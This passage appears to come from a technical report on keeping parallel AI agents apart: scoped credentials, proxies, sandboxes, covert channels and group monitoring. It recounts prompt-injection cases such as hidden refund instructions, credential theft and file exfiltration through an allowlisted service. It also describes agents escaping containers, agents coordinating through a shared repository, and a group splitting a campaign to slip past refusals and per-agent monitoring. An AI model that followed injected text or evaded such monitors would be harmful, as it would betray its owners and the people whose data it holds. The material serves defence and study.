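Suppose the payment sub-agent also has a token for its nightly work, which lets it refund any cancelled order up to €100. Order 7777 has been cancelled. The token for the complaint doesn't allow the €90 refund requested in the hidden text, but the nightly token does. If the agent uses the nightly token, it passes a possession check because it is the token's rightful holder, even though the support worker's complaint has triggered a payment that belongs to a different job.

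Proof of continuity also requires a link between the permission and the request that led to the action. Let *C₀* be the permissions that the user selects for a request, and *C₁*, *C₂* and so on the permissions at the later steps. Each step has to prove that it continues the one before, and must satisfy

*Cᵢ₊₁* ⊆ *Cᵢ*.

The last step can therefore use only permissions that were already in *C₀*. The nightly token isn't part of the chain that began with the complaint, so the service refuses the €90 payment. The rule ties the permission to the previous step instead of a named holder, so it also works when the next agent doesn't exist yet at the time of delegation.

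The mathematical result follows almost directly from the definition. The hard part is proving the link between two steps. Gallo's paper leaves it to other work to build that proof, and assumes that nobody can forge it. With a language model, it may also be unclear what the right link is. If the payment sub-agent has the complaint and the nightly list in the same context, an outside program can't easily tell which one led to a payment. A shop can get much of the benefit more simply by starting a new agent for each request and giving it only the token for that request.

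### Can a proxy or vault make things worse?

In his interview with Help Net Security, Thakker warns that a proxy becomes a confused deputy if it adds credentials to any request an agent makes. A hijacked agent can then use the shop's key without having a copy of it. If all ten agents use one credential through one proxy, the service's log still doesn't show which agent made each request.

This is a strong objection to a proxy that checks only the destination. It applies less to the proxy in the refund example, which checks the agent, the order and the amount. However, such a proxy has to parse each service's requests to find the amount, which takes much more work than replacing a placeholder. The proxy also becomes the most valuable target in the system.

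Thakker also argues that if a vault, a program that stores secrets, runs on the same machine as the agent, it hasn't protected the secret but "only moved it". That is right if the vault runs under the agent's account, where the agent may be able to read the vault's files or request the secret from it. But the conclusion seems too broad if the vault runs under another account or a chip holds the key, because the agent then can't copy the secret, although it may still be able to request its use. An attacker with administrator rights can still get around the separate account, and Ganesan excludes that case from the design's protection.

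### Misuse of rightful access

None of these designs stops an agent from doing harm with permissions it rightly has. Thakker gives the example of a support agent that reads a poisoned ticket and then, over the next week, includes the records of a few other customers in each reply to the attacker. The agent is supposed to read records and write replies, so every request carries a valid credential.

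Narrow tokens can limit individual actions more easily than their combined effect. If hidden text in fifty complaints leads to fifty refunds of €40, each within its own token's limit, the shop loses €2,000. In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combined effects as one of the main unsolved problems. Limiting the total requires a running count that every agent's requests update, and someone has to set the maximum.

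Thakker recounts how agents on one engineer's account spent about $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in roughly 36 hours. Separate identities would have shown sooner which agents were spending the money, but wouldn't have stopped them. A limit of $100 an hour on the account would have capped the loss at about $3,600. It would also have blocked any legitimate job that needed more, which is why owners are often reluctant to set low limits.

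Owners are also granting agents more access. Anthropic says in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. An owner can require a person's approval for the most harmful actions, but the agent is useful largely because it can do most things without asking.

### Which designs have researchers tested?

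There is still little research on credentials for agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, placed only two papers in its category for identity and credential delegation. Others have appeared since, but several describe systems that nobody has fully built. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), for example, presents a working prototype of a credential proxy and a plan for evaluating it, but no results.

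*AIP* (2026) reports the most detailed test of attenuated tokens, using Biscuit tokens to carry permissions along a chain of agents. The table compares its design with the others.

| Design | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of attenuated tokens (*AIP*) | Tested by its developers | Rejected all 600 attacks, added 2.35 milliseconds in a test with several agents |
| Permission that ends with part of a task (Santos-Grueiro) | Tested in controlled coding tasks | Rejected 10 of 10 later uses, against 0 of 10 without revocation |
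| Credential proxy (Docker) | In a product on sale | No published measurements |
| Credential proxy (Jin and colleagues) | Prototype | None yet |
| Keys in a security chip (Ganesan) | Proposed | No full implementation |
| Proof of continuity (Gallo) | Formal model | Proof within the model only |

AIP accounted for less than 0.1% of the total time in the test because the model took far longer to respond, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to avoid such tokens. The 600 rejected attacks are weaker evidence, because the developers chose them. The developers compared AIP only with simpler signed tokens and with no authentication, and list a comparison with OAuth as a next step.

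Santos-Grueiro's test is small, but both versions received the same permissions at the same moments and completed the same tasks, so revocation alone explains the difference.

Pluto Security examined a proxy that Anthropic offers with its hosted agents. It reports that credentials in the vault never enter the sandbox, and that network limits worked when the firm switched them on. But by default the sandbox had unrestricted internet access, so an agent could send out any customer data it had used the credentials to fetch, even though it couldn't leak the credentials themselves.

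## What do user accounts, containers and virtual machines keep apart?

An agent's sandbox determines whether the agent can read another agent's files, stop its processes or send data out. Keeping a credential out of the sandbox doesn't prevent any of these. The arrangements in use range from a harness that asks the owner for permission to a separate computer for each agent. The stronger ones separate files and processes well, often with a modest loss of speed, but they achieve little if the owner puts all the agents in one sandbox or gives them all the same keys.

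To compare the arrangements, suppose the online shop's login agent has read an injected instruction and tries to open the database agent's notes, stop the release agent's test run, and send a file to the attacker's web address.

### Approval prompts

With approval prompts, the harness pauses before certain actions and asks the developer for permission. According to Anthropic, Claude Code could originally read files freely but needed approval to write, run commands or use the network. The login agent would therefore open the notes without a prompt. The other two attempts would each trigger a prompt, and if the developer approved, nothing else would stop them.

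Anthropic's usage records show that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of these requests were presumably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also found that users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, and that this fatigue set in within weeks. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupt the agent more often. Supervising agents through prompts gets harder when there are several of them. If three agents each ask for approval 20 times an hour, the developer gets an average of one prompt a minute.

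Claude Code's newer auto mode lets a model approve the safer commands. It catches about 83% of overeager actions and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If 100 out of 10,000 commands were overeager, it would let about 17 of them through and block about 40 harmless ones. Anthropic describes it as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

Neither a prompt nor a judging model helps much when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have stopped this, because an instruction typed by the user doesn't look suspicious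 to a model. This is its main argument for enforced limits, and the exercise supports it well.

Permission prompts can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In one, a project's settings file could define a command that ran at start-up. On a shared laptop, another agent could have written that file. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user agrees before it reads project settings.

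### File and network rules in the operating system

Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux restrict a program, and any program it starts, to a list of permitted actions. The kernel blocks everything else. The rules therefore also apply to test scripts, which a harness's own restrictions don't cover. Bubblewrap, a Linux tool, works similarly by making only selected folders visible to the program.

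Anthropic added such a sandbox to Claude Code, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default it allows reading, restricts writing to the workspace and blocks the network. The agent can work within these limits without asking for permission, which reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%. The login agent could still open the database agent's notes, but it couldn't change them or send them to the attacker. If the developer later allowed internet access, the unrestricted reading would become much riskier.

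*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) explains that Landlock at first covered only files. Later versions added network ports and then signals, the messages one program uses to stop another. The signal rules need Linux 6.12 or newer, so on an older system Landlock alone wouldn't prevent the login agent from stopping the test run.

Landlock's network rules also cover port numbers but not addresses. Nearly all websites use port 443, so a rule that opens this port for the package registry also opens it for the attacker's server. Wang and Zheng's own sandbox, Sandlock, adds a supervising program that checks the address of each connection. It can also change the rules during a task. For example, it could let the login agent use the network while it installs packages, then remove that access when the tests start.

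A sandbox restricts only the commands that run inside it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can cause this process to run a command without the sandbox.

### A separate account for each agent

The developer could instead give each agent its own user account, so the kernel treats them as different users. The kernel then blocks the login agent from opening the notes, provided that the notes' permissions exclude other accounts. It also prevents the login agent from stopping the test run. But the third attempt succeeds, because an ordinary account may contact any address.

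The accounts still share the laptop's ports and temporary files folder. On Linux, each agent can normally see the others' running commands, including any password that appears in a command. Administrator rights remove most of the separation, as they did in Anthropic's language experiment.

Giving each agent its own user account needs no extra software, but it makes cooperation awkward. A file that one agent creates may be read-only for the others, and by default Git does not work in a repository that belongs to another account. The developer also has to set up each agent's logins separately. This takes time, but the agents no longer inherit all the developer's credentials.

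Separate accounts protect processes on any version of Linux, but they aren't always stronger than file and network rules, which can block network access. A developer can use both.

### Containers

A container gives its programs their own view of the machine. The login agent can't find the notes, because the database agent's folder doesn't exist in the login agent's container. It also can't stop the release agent's test run, which doesn't appear in its list of processes. Each container also has its own ports. But outgoing connections usually work unless the owner blocks them, so the third attempt would succeed without such a block.

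All containers on a machine use the same kernel, so a kernel bug that affects one container affects them all (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). On a Mac, ordinary containers run inside a Linux virtual machine (Prasakis, *SideKernel*, 2026) and share its kernel. An agent that exploited a bug in that kernel would reach the other agents' containers before it reached the Mac itself.

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports tests in which advanced models often escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes, but none solved the hardest scenarios.

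### Containers with an intermediate kernel

Programs use system calls to request services from the kernel, such as reading a file or starting another program. In an ordinary container, these calls go straight to the host's kernel, where a bug may let the program escape the container. gVisor, a sandbox developed at Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host kernel. When a sandboxed program makes the call to read a file, gVisor's own implementation of that call handles it (Bogomolov, 2023, *Releasing Systrap*). gVisor may then request the data from the host kernel, but it never passes the program's call on directly.

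For the login agent's three attempts, gVisor works like an ordinary container. It differs only if the agent tries to exploit the kernel, because the agent would first have to find a flaw in gVisor. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) still rates gVisor as weaker than a full virtual machine, because it relies on the host's operating system. gVisor also lacks some system calls, so some programs don't run in it.

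Anthropic runs Claude's code from the claude.ai chat product in gVisor on its own servers. Each session gets temporary files and no access to the user's computer. This keeps possible damage small but leaves Claude without a permanent workspace.

### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so if the login agent exploits a kernel bug, it gains control only of its own virtual machine. To get further, it would have to break through the program that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud service uses for customers' code, keeps that program small by offering only a few simulated devices. Its virtual machines also start quickly, which *Tracekit Box* gives as the reason each job can have its own.

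The login agent does not find the notes or the test run inside such a virtual machine. Network access again needs separate rules, because a virtual machine with an open internet connection can contact the attacker as easily as the laptop can.

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its product for general office work on a user's own computer. It reasoned that a developer can often judge whether a command is dangerous, but an office worker shouldn't have to. From the user's files, Claude can see only the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. An administrator can also make a folder read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them.

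The first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so no process outside could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product became unusable. The company then moved the agent's loop outside and ran only code inside. It says this barely affected security, because the virtual machine still limits what the code can reach. That seems right for commands, but a process outside the virtual machine can now make a wrong decision.

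The separation also hid the agent from the customers' security software, which could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what happened inside it. Administrators can now collect records afterwards, though Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. An owner who ran ten agents in separate virtual machines would have this monitoring gap for each one.

### Separate computers

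Giving each agent its own computer removes the last parts they share, which are the processor, the memory and the program that runs the virtual machines. The login agent could then reach the notes or the test run only over the network. This setup would still need network rules, and the computers may still hold the same keys. It also costs much more, because a busy computer can't use an idle one's memory.

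The table shows what each arrangement separates when the owner sets it up properly.

| Arrangement | Files | Processes | Network | Credentials | Kernel | Common services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts, one account | Common | Each agent can stop the others' | Common, including ports | All of the account's | Common | All |
| File and network rules | Writing limited to listed folders, reading often open | Protected if the rules cover signals | Blocked, or limited by port or address | Those in readable files | Common | Those that the rules allow |
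| One account per agent | Private if the permissions say so | Visible, but only their own agent can stop them | Common, including ports | Each account's own | Common | All |
| Container | Own, plus folders the owner opens | Own | Own ports, outgoing access usually open | Those the owner puts in | Common | Those it can reach over the network |
| Container with gVisor | As in a container | Own | As in a container | Those the owner puts in | Own, on top of the common one | As in a container |
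| Small virtual machine | Own, plus folders the owner opens | Own | Own ports, outgoing access set by the owner | Those the owner puts in | Own | As in a container |
| Separate computer | Own | Own | Own connection | Those the owner puts on it | Own | As in a container |

The last column hardly changes below the first three rows, because a package repository or database that several agents need is still shared however strongly the agents are isolated from each other.

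### One sandbox for each agent: OpenShell

Several of these mechanisms can protect the same agent, as in OpenShell, an open-source program from the chip maker NVIDIA. The following description comes from NVIDIA, which also sells hardware for running OpenShell.

NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate parallel AI agents* (2026) describes a setup in which each agent gets its own container. The agent runs inside it under an account without administrator rights, Landlock limits which files the agent can access, and a filter blocks risky system calls. The sandbox also has its own network connection and its own credentials, which OpenShell removes when the owner deletes the sandbox. Owners who want a separate kernel can use a small virtual machine instead of the container, according to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers*.

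The login agent would fail at all three attempts. The notes and the test run are in other containers, and every outgoing connection must pass through a proxy, which refuses any address the owner hasn't listed. The proxy also checks which program is making the connection, so the owner could, for instance, let Git contact the code repository but block a script the agent has just written from doing so. If somebody replaces the Git program during the session, its digital fingerprint no longer matches and the proxy refuses the connection.

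Some of the default settings are looser than this description suggests. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists three that matter here:

- If the kernel doesn't support Landlock, the sandbox starts anyway, without those file limits, and records a serious warning.
- If the owner writes rules for individual web requests, such as "read but don't delete", the proxy at first only records violations and lets the requests through.
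- On clusters of servers, OpenShell doesn't turn on a feature that would leave an escaped agent with an unprivileged account on the host.

The owner can change all of these defaults, which exist because strict rules that nobody has tested are likely to break an agent's work. Under the defaults, though, a rule the owner has written may not be enforced.

NVIDIA's descriptions also differ on the location of the supervisor, which starts the agent and checks its requests. *How OpenShell Works* places it inside every sandbox, while NVIDIA (2026) writes in a blog post of 21 October that it runs completely separately. The design may have changed in between. A supervisor outside the sandbox is safer because an agent that gains control of its container can't tamper with the supervisor as easily.

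The only published test is NVIDIA's own. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes twelve sessions, nine hours in total, in which agents tried to get permission to write to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions about their requests and wrongly approved one that contained this permission. OpenShell rejected the resulting rule before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. This illustrates why a fixed check should follow a model's judgement. But the test covered one kind of attack on one target and lasted only nine hours, compared with the days that OpenAI's agents spent on Hugging Face.

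### Failures in real deployments

NVIDIA also has a red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Over six months, it examined several agents, most of them connected to chat services. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the same four failures kept recurring.

Some agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network. Any colleague who could message such an agent could therefore get it to use that person's access on their behalf, which is known as a confused deputy problem.

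Many agents could run any code. Owners often tried to prevent misuse by having a second model review commands or by allowing only commands on a list. But a coding agent has to run tests and install packages, and both can execute whatever code the tests or packages contain. Reviewing models tended to approve these commands because they are a normal part of programming.

Many had no limits on outgoing connections. Where limits existed, the red team had to work through the agent itself, which made its attacks slower and less reliable.

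Agents had access to passwords and tokens in plain text. Network limits didn't fully solve this, because the red team could still persuade an agent to reveal its credentials in the chat.

The red team also points out that an agent without a command line can still get code to run by writing to a settings file that another program loads later. This matters especially when agents share an account. If the login agent adds a line to the file that every new terminal window reads, the release agent's next terminal will run that line with the release agent's permissions. The red team therefore recommends that the operating system confine all writing to a workspace from which nothing can run.

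That advice suits a chat assistant, but a coding agent needs a workspace where it can run the code it writes. The red team also recommends avoiding command-line tools wherever possible, which is equally hard for a coding agent. Its other advice seems more useful for coding agents. It recommends running commands in an isolated environment, blocking outgoing connections by default and keeping long-lived credentials out of reach. NVIDIA names OpenShell as one of the suitable sandboxes. It doesn't state how many agents it tested or how many had each fault, so its list doesn't show how common the faults are.

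### Start-up time and speed

Wang and Zheng measured how long a trivial command takes to start under Sandlock and under Docker, the most widely used container program. They also list typical startup times for other sandboxes but don't appear to have measured these themselves.

| Sandbox | Time to start |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 6 milliseconds (measured) |
| Bubblewrap | About 30 milliseconds (listed) |
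| Firecracker | About 100 milliseconds (listed) |
| gVisor | About 200 milliseconds (listed) |
| Docker | About 260 milliseconds (measured, 44 times Sandlock's time) |

These times matter if every command gets a new sandbox. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute would spend nearly 8 seconds of each minute waiting for Docker, but about 0.2 seconds waiting for Sandlock. If each agent keeps one container for a whole session, it waits a quarter of a second once. Start-up time is therefore a weak reason to avoid containers or virtual machines if the owner only wants to keep agents apart.

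The order in the table isn't certain either. *Nanvix* (2026) presents a new operating system for short tasks, which started about 100 times faster than Firecracker booted Linux, but only 6 to 11 times faster than gVisor and a similar system. That would make Firecracker roughly ten times slower than gVisor, whereas Wang and Zheng list it as twice as fast. The results probably depend on how much of the start-up each measurement includes. Firecracker machines started about as fast as Nanvix when they were restored from the saved state of a running machine instead of booted.

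Once a program is running, how much a sandbox slows it depends on what the program does. Redis, a fast database, handled as many requests under Sandlock as without any sandbox, but about 76% as many in Docker. Wang and Zheng ran all of these tests on one small computer, and they had designed Sandlock for this kind of use.

gVisor slows a program mainly when it makes system calls. A basic call takes about 800 nanoseconds, compared with 70 without gVisor (gVisor, 2021). A test run with ten million calls would take about 7 seconds longer, which is hardly noticeable if it normally lasts six minutes. Reading and writing files adds a longer delay, because gVisor then has to involve the host's kernel as well. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, calculations in memory aren't affected once the program has its memory.

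The healthcare company in *Caging the Agents* found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20–40% slower. It considers both acceptable because the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. This reasoning is convincing for an assistant that mostly reads and writes messages. But a coding agent that compiles a large project may read many thousands of files between two responses, so the slower reads would delay it much more.

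### Memory

Memory use is probably the more serious drawback of virtual machines. *ParaCell* (2026) recorded the memory use of Claude Code once a second during programming tasks and found that it rose and fell sharply. Virtual machines handle this poorly because they either adjust their memory slowly or hold more than they need.

For example, suppose each of ten agents normally needs 1 gigabyte of memory, but 4 gigabytes while it builds the project. If two agents build at a time, ten containers need about 8 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 16 gigabytes. A virtual machine that doesn't return memory after a build keeps its 4 gigabytes, so ten of them hold 40 gigabytes once every agent has built the project. The developer's laptop may have enough memory for the containers but not for the virtual machines.

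Each virtual machine also needs memory for its own copy of Linux. In the *Nanvix* measurements, a program in a small Linux virtual machine took up about ten times as much memory as the same program under Nanvix. According to the gVisor project, gVisor avoids some of this memory use by taking memory as its programs need it instead of reserving a fixed amount.

### Setting up every sandbox

A new sandbox lacks the developer's tools. Before the login agent can start, someone has to install the programming language, the shop's packages, a test browser and a test database, then do the same for the other agents. The developer can instead prepare one image (a stored copy of a complete system) and start every sandbox from it. But the image has to contain whatever any agent might need, and the programs still take time to load.

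*Readie* (2026) reduces this delay by saving sandboxes with common packages already loaded into memory and choosing a suitable one for each new piece of code. This method shortened both start-up and total time in a test with 15,000 scripts. The paper also warns against faster methods that let different requests share live memory, because these can weaken the separation between the requests.

Users seem to care more about the work of setting up and using a sandbox than about milliseconds of delay. Prasakis asked 68 users of coding agents about sandboxes. 26 (38.2%) were using one, 7 had stopped, and 35 (51.5%) had never tried one. Of the 33 who had used one, 8 mentioned trouble with ports and networking, 8 disliked having to set everything up again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Most of those who had never used one hadn't considered it.

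Prasakis found the participants through professional contacts, a start-up community and a university course, and calls the survey informal. A third of the participants worked in security, so the share of sandbox users among all developers may well be lower.

Prasakis built a sandbox called SideKernel, which runs Claude Code in a small virtual machine on a Mac. To make the sandbox more convenient, it opens the current folder automatically, copies Claude's skills from the Mac and makes the sandbox's ports available on the Mac. SideKernel and Docker's sandbox product each passed 19 of 23 tests of useful features, while three others passed 12, but Prasakis chose the tests himself. He accepts some risks in return for convenience. For instance, a hostile agent could offer a harmful service on a port that SideKernel then opens on the Mac.

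The best compromise for the three agents on the laptop is probably to run each in its own container and limit its outgoing connections to the services it needs. This prevents nearly all accidental interference and takes much less memory than virtual machines. If the agents regularly run code from strangers, virtual machines, which have separate kernels, are worth the extra memory. Wang and Zheng likewise recommend a small virtual machine when hostile users share a computer, because their own sandbox doesn't protect against kernel flaws.

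### Mistakes that undo the isolation

The most common shortcut is to put all the agents in one sandbox. This is less work to set up, and it happens by default when an orchestrator starts its sub-agents inside its own sandbox. A shared sandbox protects the rest of the laptop from the agents but not the agents from each other. The login agent can still open the notes and stop the test run.

A developer may also build ten separate sandboxes but copy the same password file into each. The login agent then can't touch the database agent's files, but it can log in to the database and delete the database agent's work there. A credential proxy or a separate key for each agent prevents this. For Cowork, Anthropic gives each session its own limited token, which it can revoke without affecting the user's login.

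Sharing folders between sandboxes can bring back much of the original problem. If all ten agents can write to the same project folder, they can overwrite each other's changes even when each runs in its own virtual machine. A link inside a permitted folder may also point to a file outside it, so the sandbox has to follow the link before checking whether access is allowed. If the agents only need to read a shared folder, making it read-only avoids most of these problems.

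Lists of allowed network destinations cause subtler mistakes, because people assume that every destination on them is safe. Cowork had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service, since Claude can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for the same service, and Claude used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

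Anthropic now treats each entry on such a list as permission to do everything the service offers. Its proxy accepts only requests with the session's own token. The company says the virtual machine and gVisor held up in its products while the proxy it wrote itself failed, so it advises others to rely on established tools where they can. The evidence is one company's account of the failures it chose to publish, but the advice makes sense because many more people have tried to break the established tools.

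Temporary exceptions can also last longer than the owner intended. When an OpenShell user approves a new address, the approval lasts until somebody deletes that sandbox. SideKernel has a command that saves the installed programs and settings for use in later sandboxes. If the login agent has altered a tool before the developer runs this command, the release agent may start the next day with the altered tool, even though their virtual machines are otherwise separate. The developer can avoid this by saving only from a sandbox in which no agent has worked yet.

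## What do isolated agents still share?

Separate sandboxes keep agents' files and processes apart, but agents can still influence each other through any service they share. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had exchanged messages, mainly through a package repository. An owner can close the widest of these channels with modest effort. Closing all of them is rarely practical, so the owner also has to test and watch the agents as a group, and be able to stop them all at once.

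### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. In his example, a customer gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. The program might do its job badly or leak the data to its owner. Lampson points out that the customer would have wrong results as evidence of bad work, but usually no sign of a leak.

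Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places one program can write to and another can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program has to produce anyway, such as a bill whose amount could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels, in his narrow sense, are effects that nobody meant to carry information, such as how much a program slows the computer down. Many of these are timing channels, which convey information by when something happens rather than what happens (Shmatikov, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*). They are hard to remove because they are typically a side effect of software that works properly, so there may be no bug to fix (*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*).

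OpenAI's agents used storage channels by writing folder names and files that other agents could read. As far as the published accounts show, they didn't need anything subtler.

The safest rule would forbid a confined program to call any other program. Lampson calls this "quite impractical", because the program couldn't even request a file from the operating system. He proposes instead that anything a confined program calls must be either trustworthy or confined too. OpenAI's setup broke this rule, because its confined agents called a package repository that was neither.

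### A stricter condition

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, define a condition called noninterference. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group can see. Let *w* be the full sequence of commands that all users give, and let *w* − *G* be the same sequence without the commands of group *G*. Then *G* doesn't interfere with user *u* if, for every possible *w*,

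view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, *w* − *G*).

Noninterference is stricter than an ordinary access rule. Suppose the database agent creates a folder called "backup" in a common repository. If the login agent asks for that folder and is told "permission denied", it learns that the folder exists. Under noninterference, the answer must be "not found". Each agent also needs, in effect, a separate set of names, because if the login agent couldn't create its own "backup" folder, it would learn that the name was taken.

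The developer can test for a channel between the agents by running a fixed script of the login agent's commands twice, once with the database agent active and once without it, and comparing the outputs. A live login agent wouldn't work for this test, because a language model may act differently on each run even if nothing else changes. Any difference that the database agent caused reveals a channel. If the outputs match, there may still be a channel that these commands didn't reveal.

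Noninterference covers timing only if the "view" includes when each output arrives. Goguen and Meseguer also don't try to prevent users from drawing conclusions by combining facts they are allowed to see.

*Proof of Separability* (Rushby, 1982) describes complete separation, in which a shared computer looks to each user exactly like a private one. If the shop's ten agents were completely separated, none of them could tell that the other nine existed.

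### How much fits through a small channel

A channel that carries one bit a second can leak a 256-bit secret key, a common size, in a little over four minutes. In a day, it can carry 10.8 kilobytes.

| Rate | A 256-bit key | A customer list of 30 kilobytes | Total in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit a second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 2.8 days | 10.8 kilobytes |
| One bit a minute | 4 hours 16 minutes | 167 days | 180 bytes |

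Noise slows a channel but doesn't close it. If the receiver gets a quarter of the bits wrong at random, the channel's theoretical capacity is about 0.19 useful bits for each bit sent. Sending the key then takes at least 23 minutes instead of four. Lampson notes that when programs affect each other's speed, a suitable code can get information through however small the effect is, as long as it isn't zero.

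Short-lived credentials help only if the channel is too slow to send a whole credential before it expires. A 256-bit credential that is valid for 15 minutes takes a little over four minutes to send at one bit a second, but at one bit a minute only 15 bits get through in time, too few to be useful to the receiver.

A narrow channel is too slow for heavy traffic. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about a week. Even if each had only 100 characters, a channel of one bit a second would have needed about 21 months to carry them. A timing channel also requires a sender and a receiver that use the same code, so an accidental leak is unlikely. For most owners, storage channels are therefore the more urgent problem, and timing channels matter mainly when an agent holds a short, valuable secret.

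### What common services reveal

Each service that sandboxed agents share lets one agent notice something about the others.

| Service | What an agent may notice | Main remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package repository | Files and folders that others have added | Read-only copy | New packages have to wait for approval |
| Download cache | Whether a file arrives quickly because someone fetched it before | Separate cache for each agent | More downloads and disk space |
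| Logs | Entries that others have caused | Agents may add entries but not read them | Agents can't use the log to find faults |
| Job queue | Others' job names, and how long the wait is | Hidden names and reserved places | Places stand empty |
| Rate limit | Refused requests when others are busy | Fixed quota for each agent | Unused quota is lost |
| Outside website | Anything that others post there | No posting, or only a few permitted sites | Agents can do less |

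The developer controls the first five services or can ask the provider to change them. On an outside website, the developer can restrict only what the shop's own agents do.

### The price of each defence

Giving each agent its own instance of a service is the most thorough remedy. This is easy on a laptop with three agents, but every additional agent needs more storage and another copy that somebody has to keep up to date. If a package repository takes up 8 gigabytes, ten full copies take up 80 gigabytes, and 20,000 take up 160 terabytes. The owner can save most of the space by giving all the agents one read-only base and storing only each agent's additions separately. With 0.2 gigabytes of additions each, ten agents would need 10 gigabytes instead of 80. The shared base could still leave a timing channel, but agents couldn't write messages in it.

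Many agents only need to fetch packages, so a read-only copy is often enough. This would have blocked the first notes at OpenAI. It might not have blocked the later ones, because agents gained administrator rights over the repository, and a read-only rule depends on the security of the program that enforces it.

Sometimes one agent has to read a file while another is changing it. A simple lock makes the writer wait, which reveals that somebody is reading. Lampson suggests giving the reader its own copy as soon as someone else tries to write, so the writer can continue without learning that the file was in use. Databases and many modern file systems can already make such copies efficiently.

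Lampson proposes letting the caller decide in advance what goes into covert and legitimate channels. A fixed price for a job reveals nothing about the data, unlike one that depends on the work. Giving each agent a fixed quota applies the same idea, because one agent's activity then doesn't affect how many requests the others can make. Lampson recognises that such measures can take a lot of resources, and suggests limiting the channel's capacity instead if the customer can accept some leakage. For example, a queue that reports its state only once a minute reveals much less than one that reports it continuously.

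The easiest defence is often to remove a service that the task doesn't require. An agent that corrects the text of product pages doesn't need a package repository. However, the owner should check that the agent can still do its task, because agents that lack something they need may start looking for each other, as agents did at OpenAI.

### Why complete separation is rarely practical

The shop's agents have to share some things because they all change the same shop. The login agent will eventually see what the database agent has done. Their finished code is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, and closing it would defeat the purpose of having the agents. The owner can instead put a check between the agents, such as a program that tests the code before anyone else sees it. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference rules allow for this, because they can let information pass from one party to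 another only through a third.

Owners also cannot easily tell whether a list of channels is complete. In 1973, Lampson doubted there would be a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and today's cloud services are far more complex than the computers of that time. Most owners can reasonably start by removing unnecessary services, then make the rest read-only where possible, and reserve fixed quotas and separate machines for agents that hold valuable secrets.

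### Records that look harmless one at a time

Agents can also cause harm together without exchanging any data. Suppose 40 agents each check a supplier's website 25 times a minute, within their individual limits of 30. The supplier receives 1,000 requests a minute, and its website fails. Each agent's log looks normal, so the problem is visible only in the combined traffic.

According to Anderson, the hacking group GTG-1002 exploited this when it used Claude for a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had one instance divide the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks for sub-agents, and neither the model's refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring stopped it. Anderson also cites work by Makins et al. showing that monitoring each agent's record separately fails against this kind of division. To his knowledge, all current monitoring checks each record separately.

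A group monitor needs data on which agents belong together and what they have in common. It doesn't have to compare every pair of agents. If only 12 of a thousand agents wrote to the package repository, the monitor can start with the 66 pairs among those 12. It can also keep running totals, such as all requests to one website, and raise an alarm when agents write to a service they should only read. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* argues that group-level monitoring matters most for subtle incidents with no single point of failure.

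If the monitor is a language model, Anderson recommends using a different model from the one the agents use, ideally from a different family, because copies of one model may go wrong in the same way at the same time. The owner then has to pay for a second model and give it access to every agent's records. This access makes the monitor a valuable target, so it should be able to read the records but not act on the services.

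### What current tests of groups measure

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes tests of several instances working together. In one arrangement, five or ten equal agents, one of them the lead, worked on a task and messaged each other. In the other, a lead agent could start any number of sub-agents.

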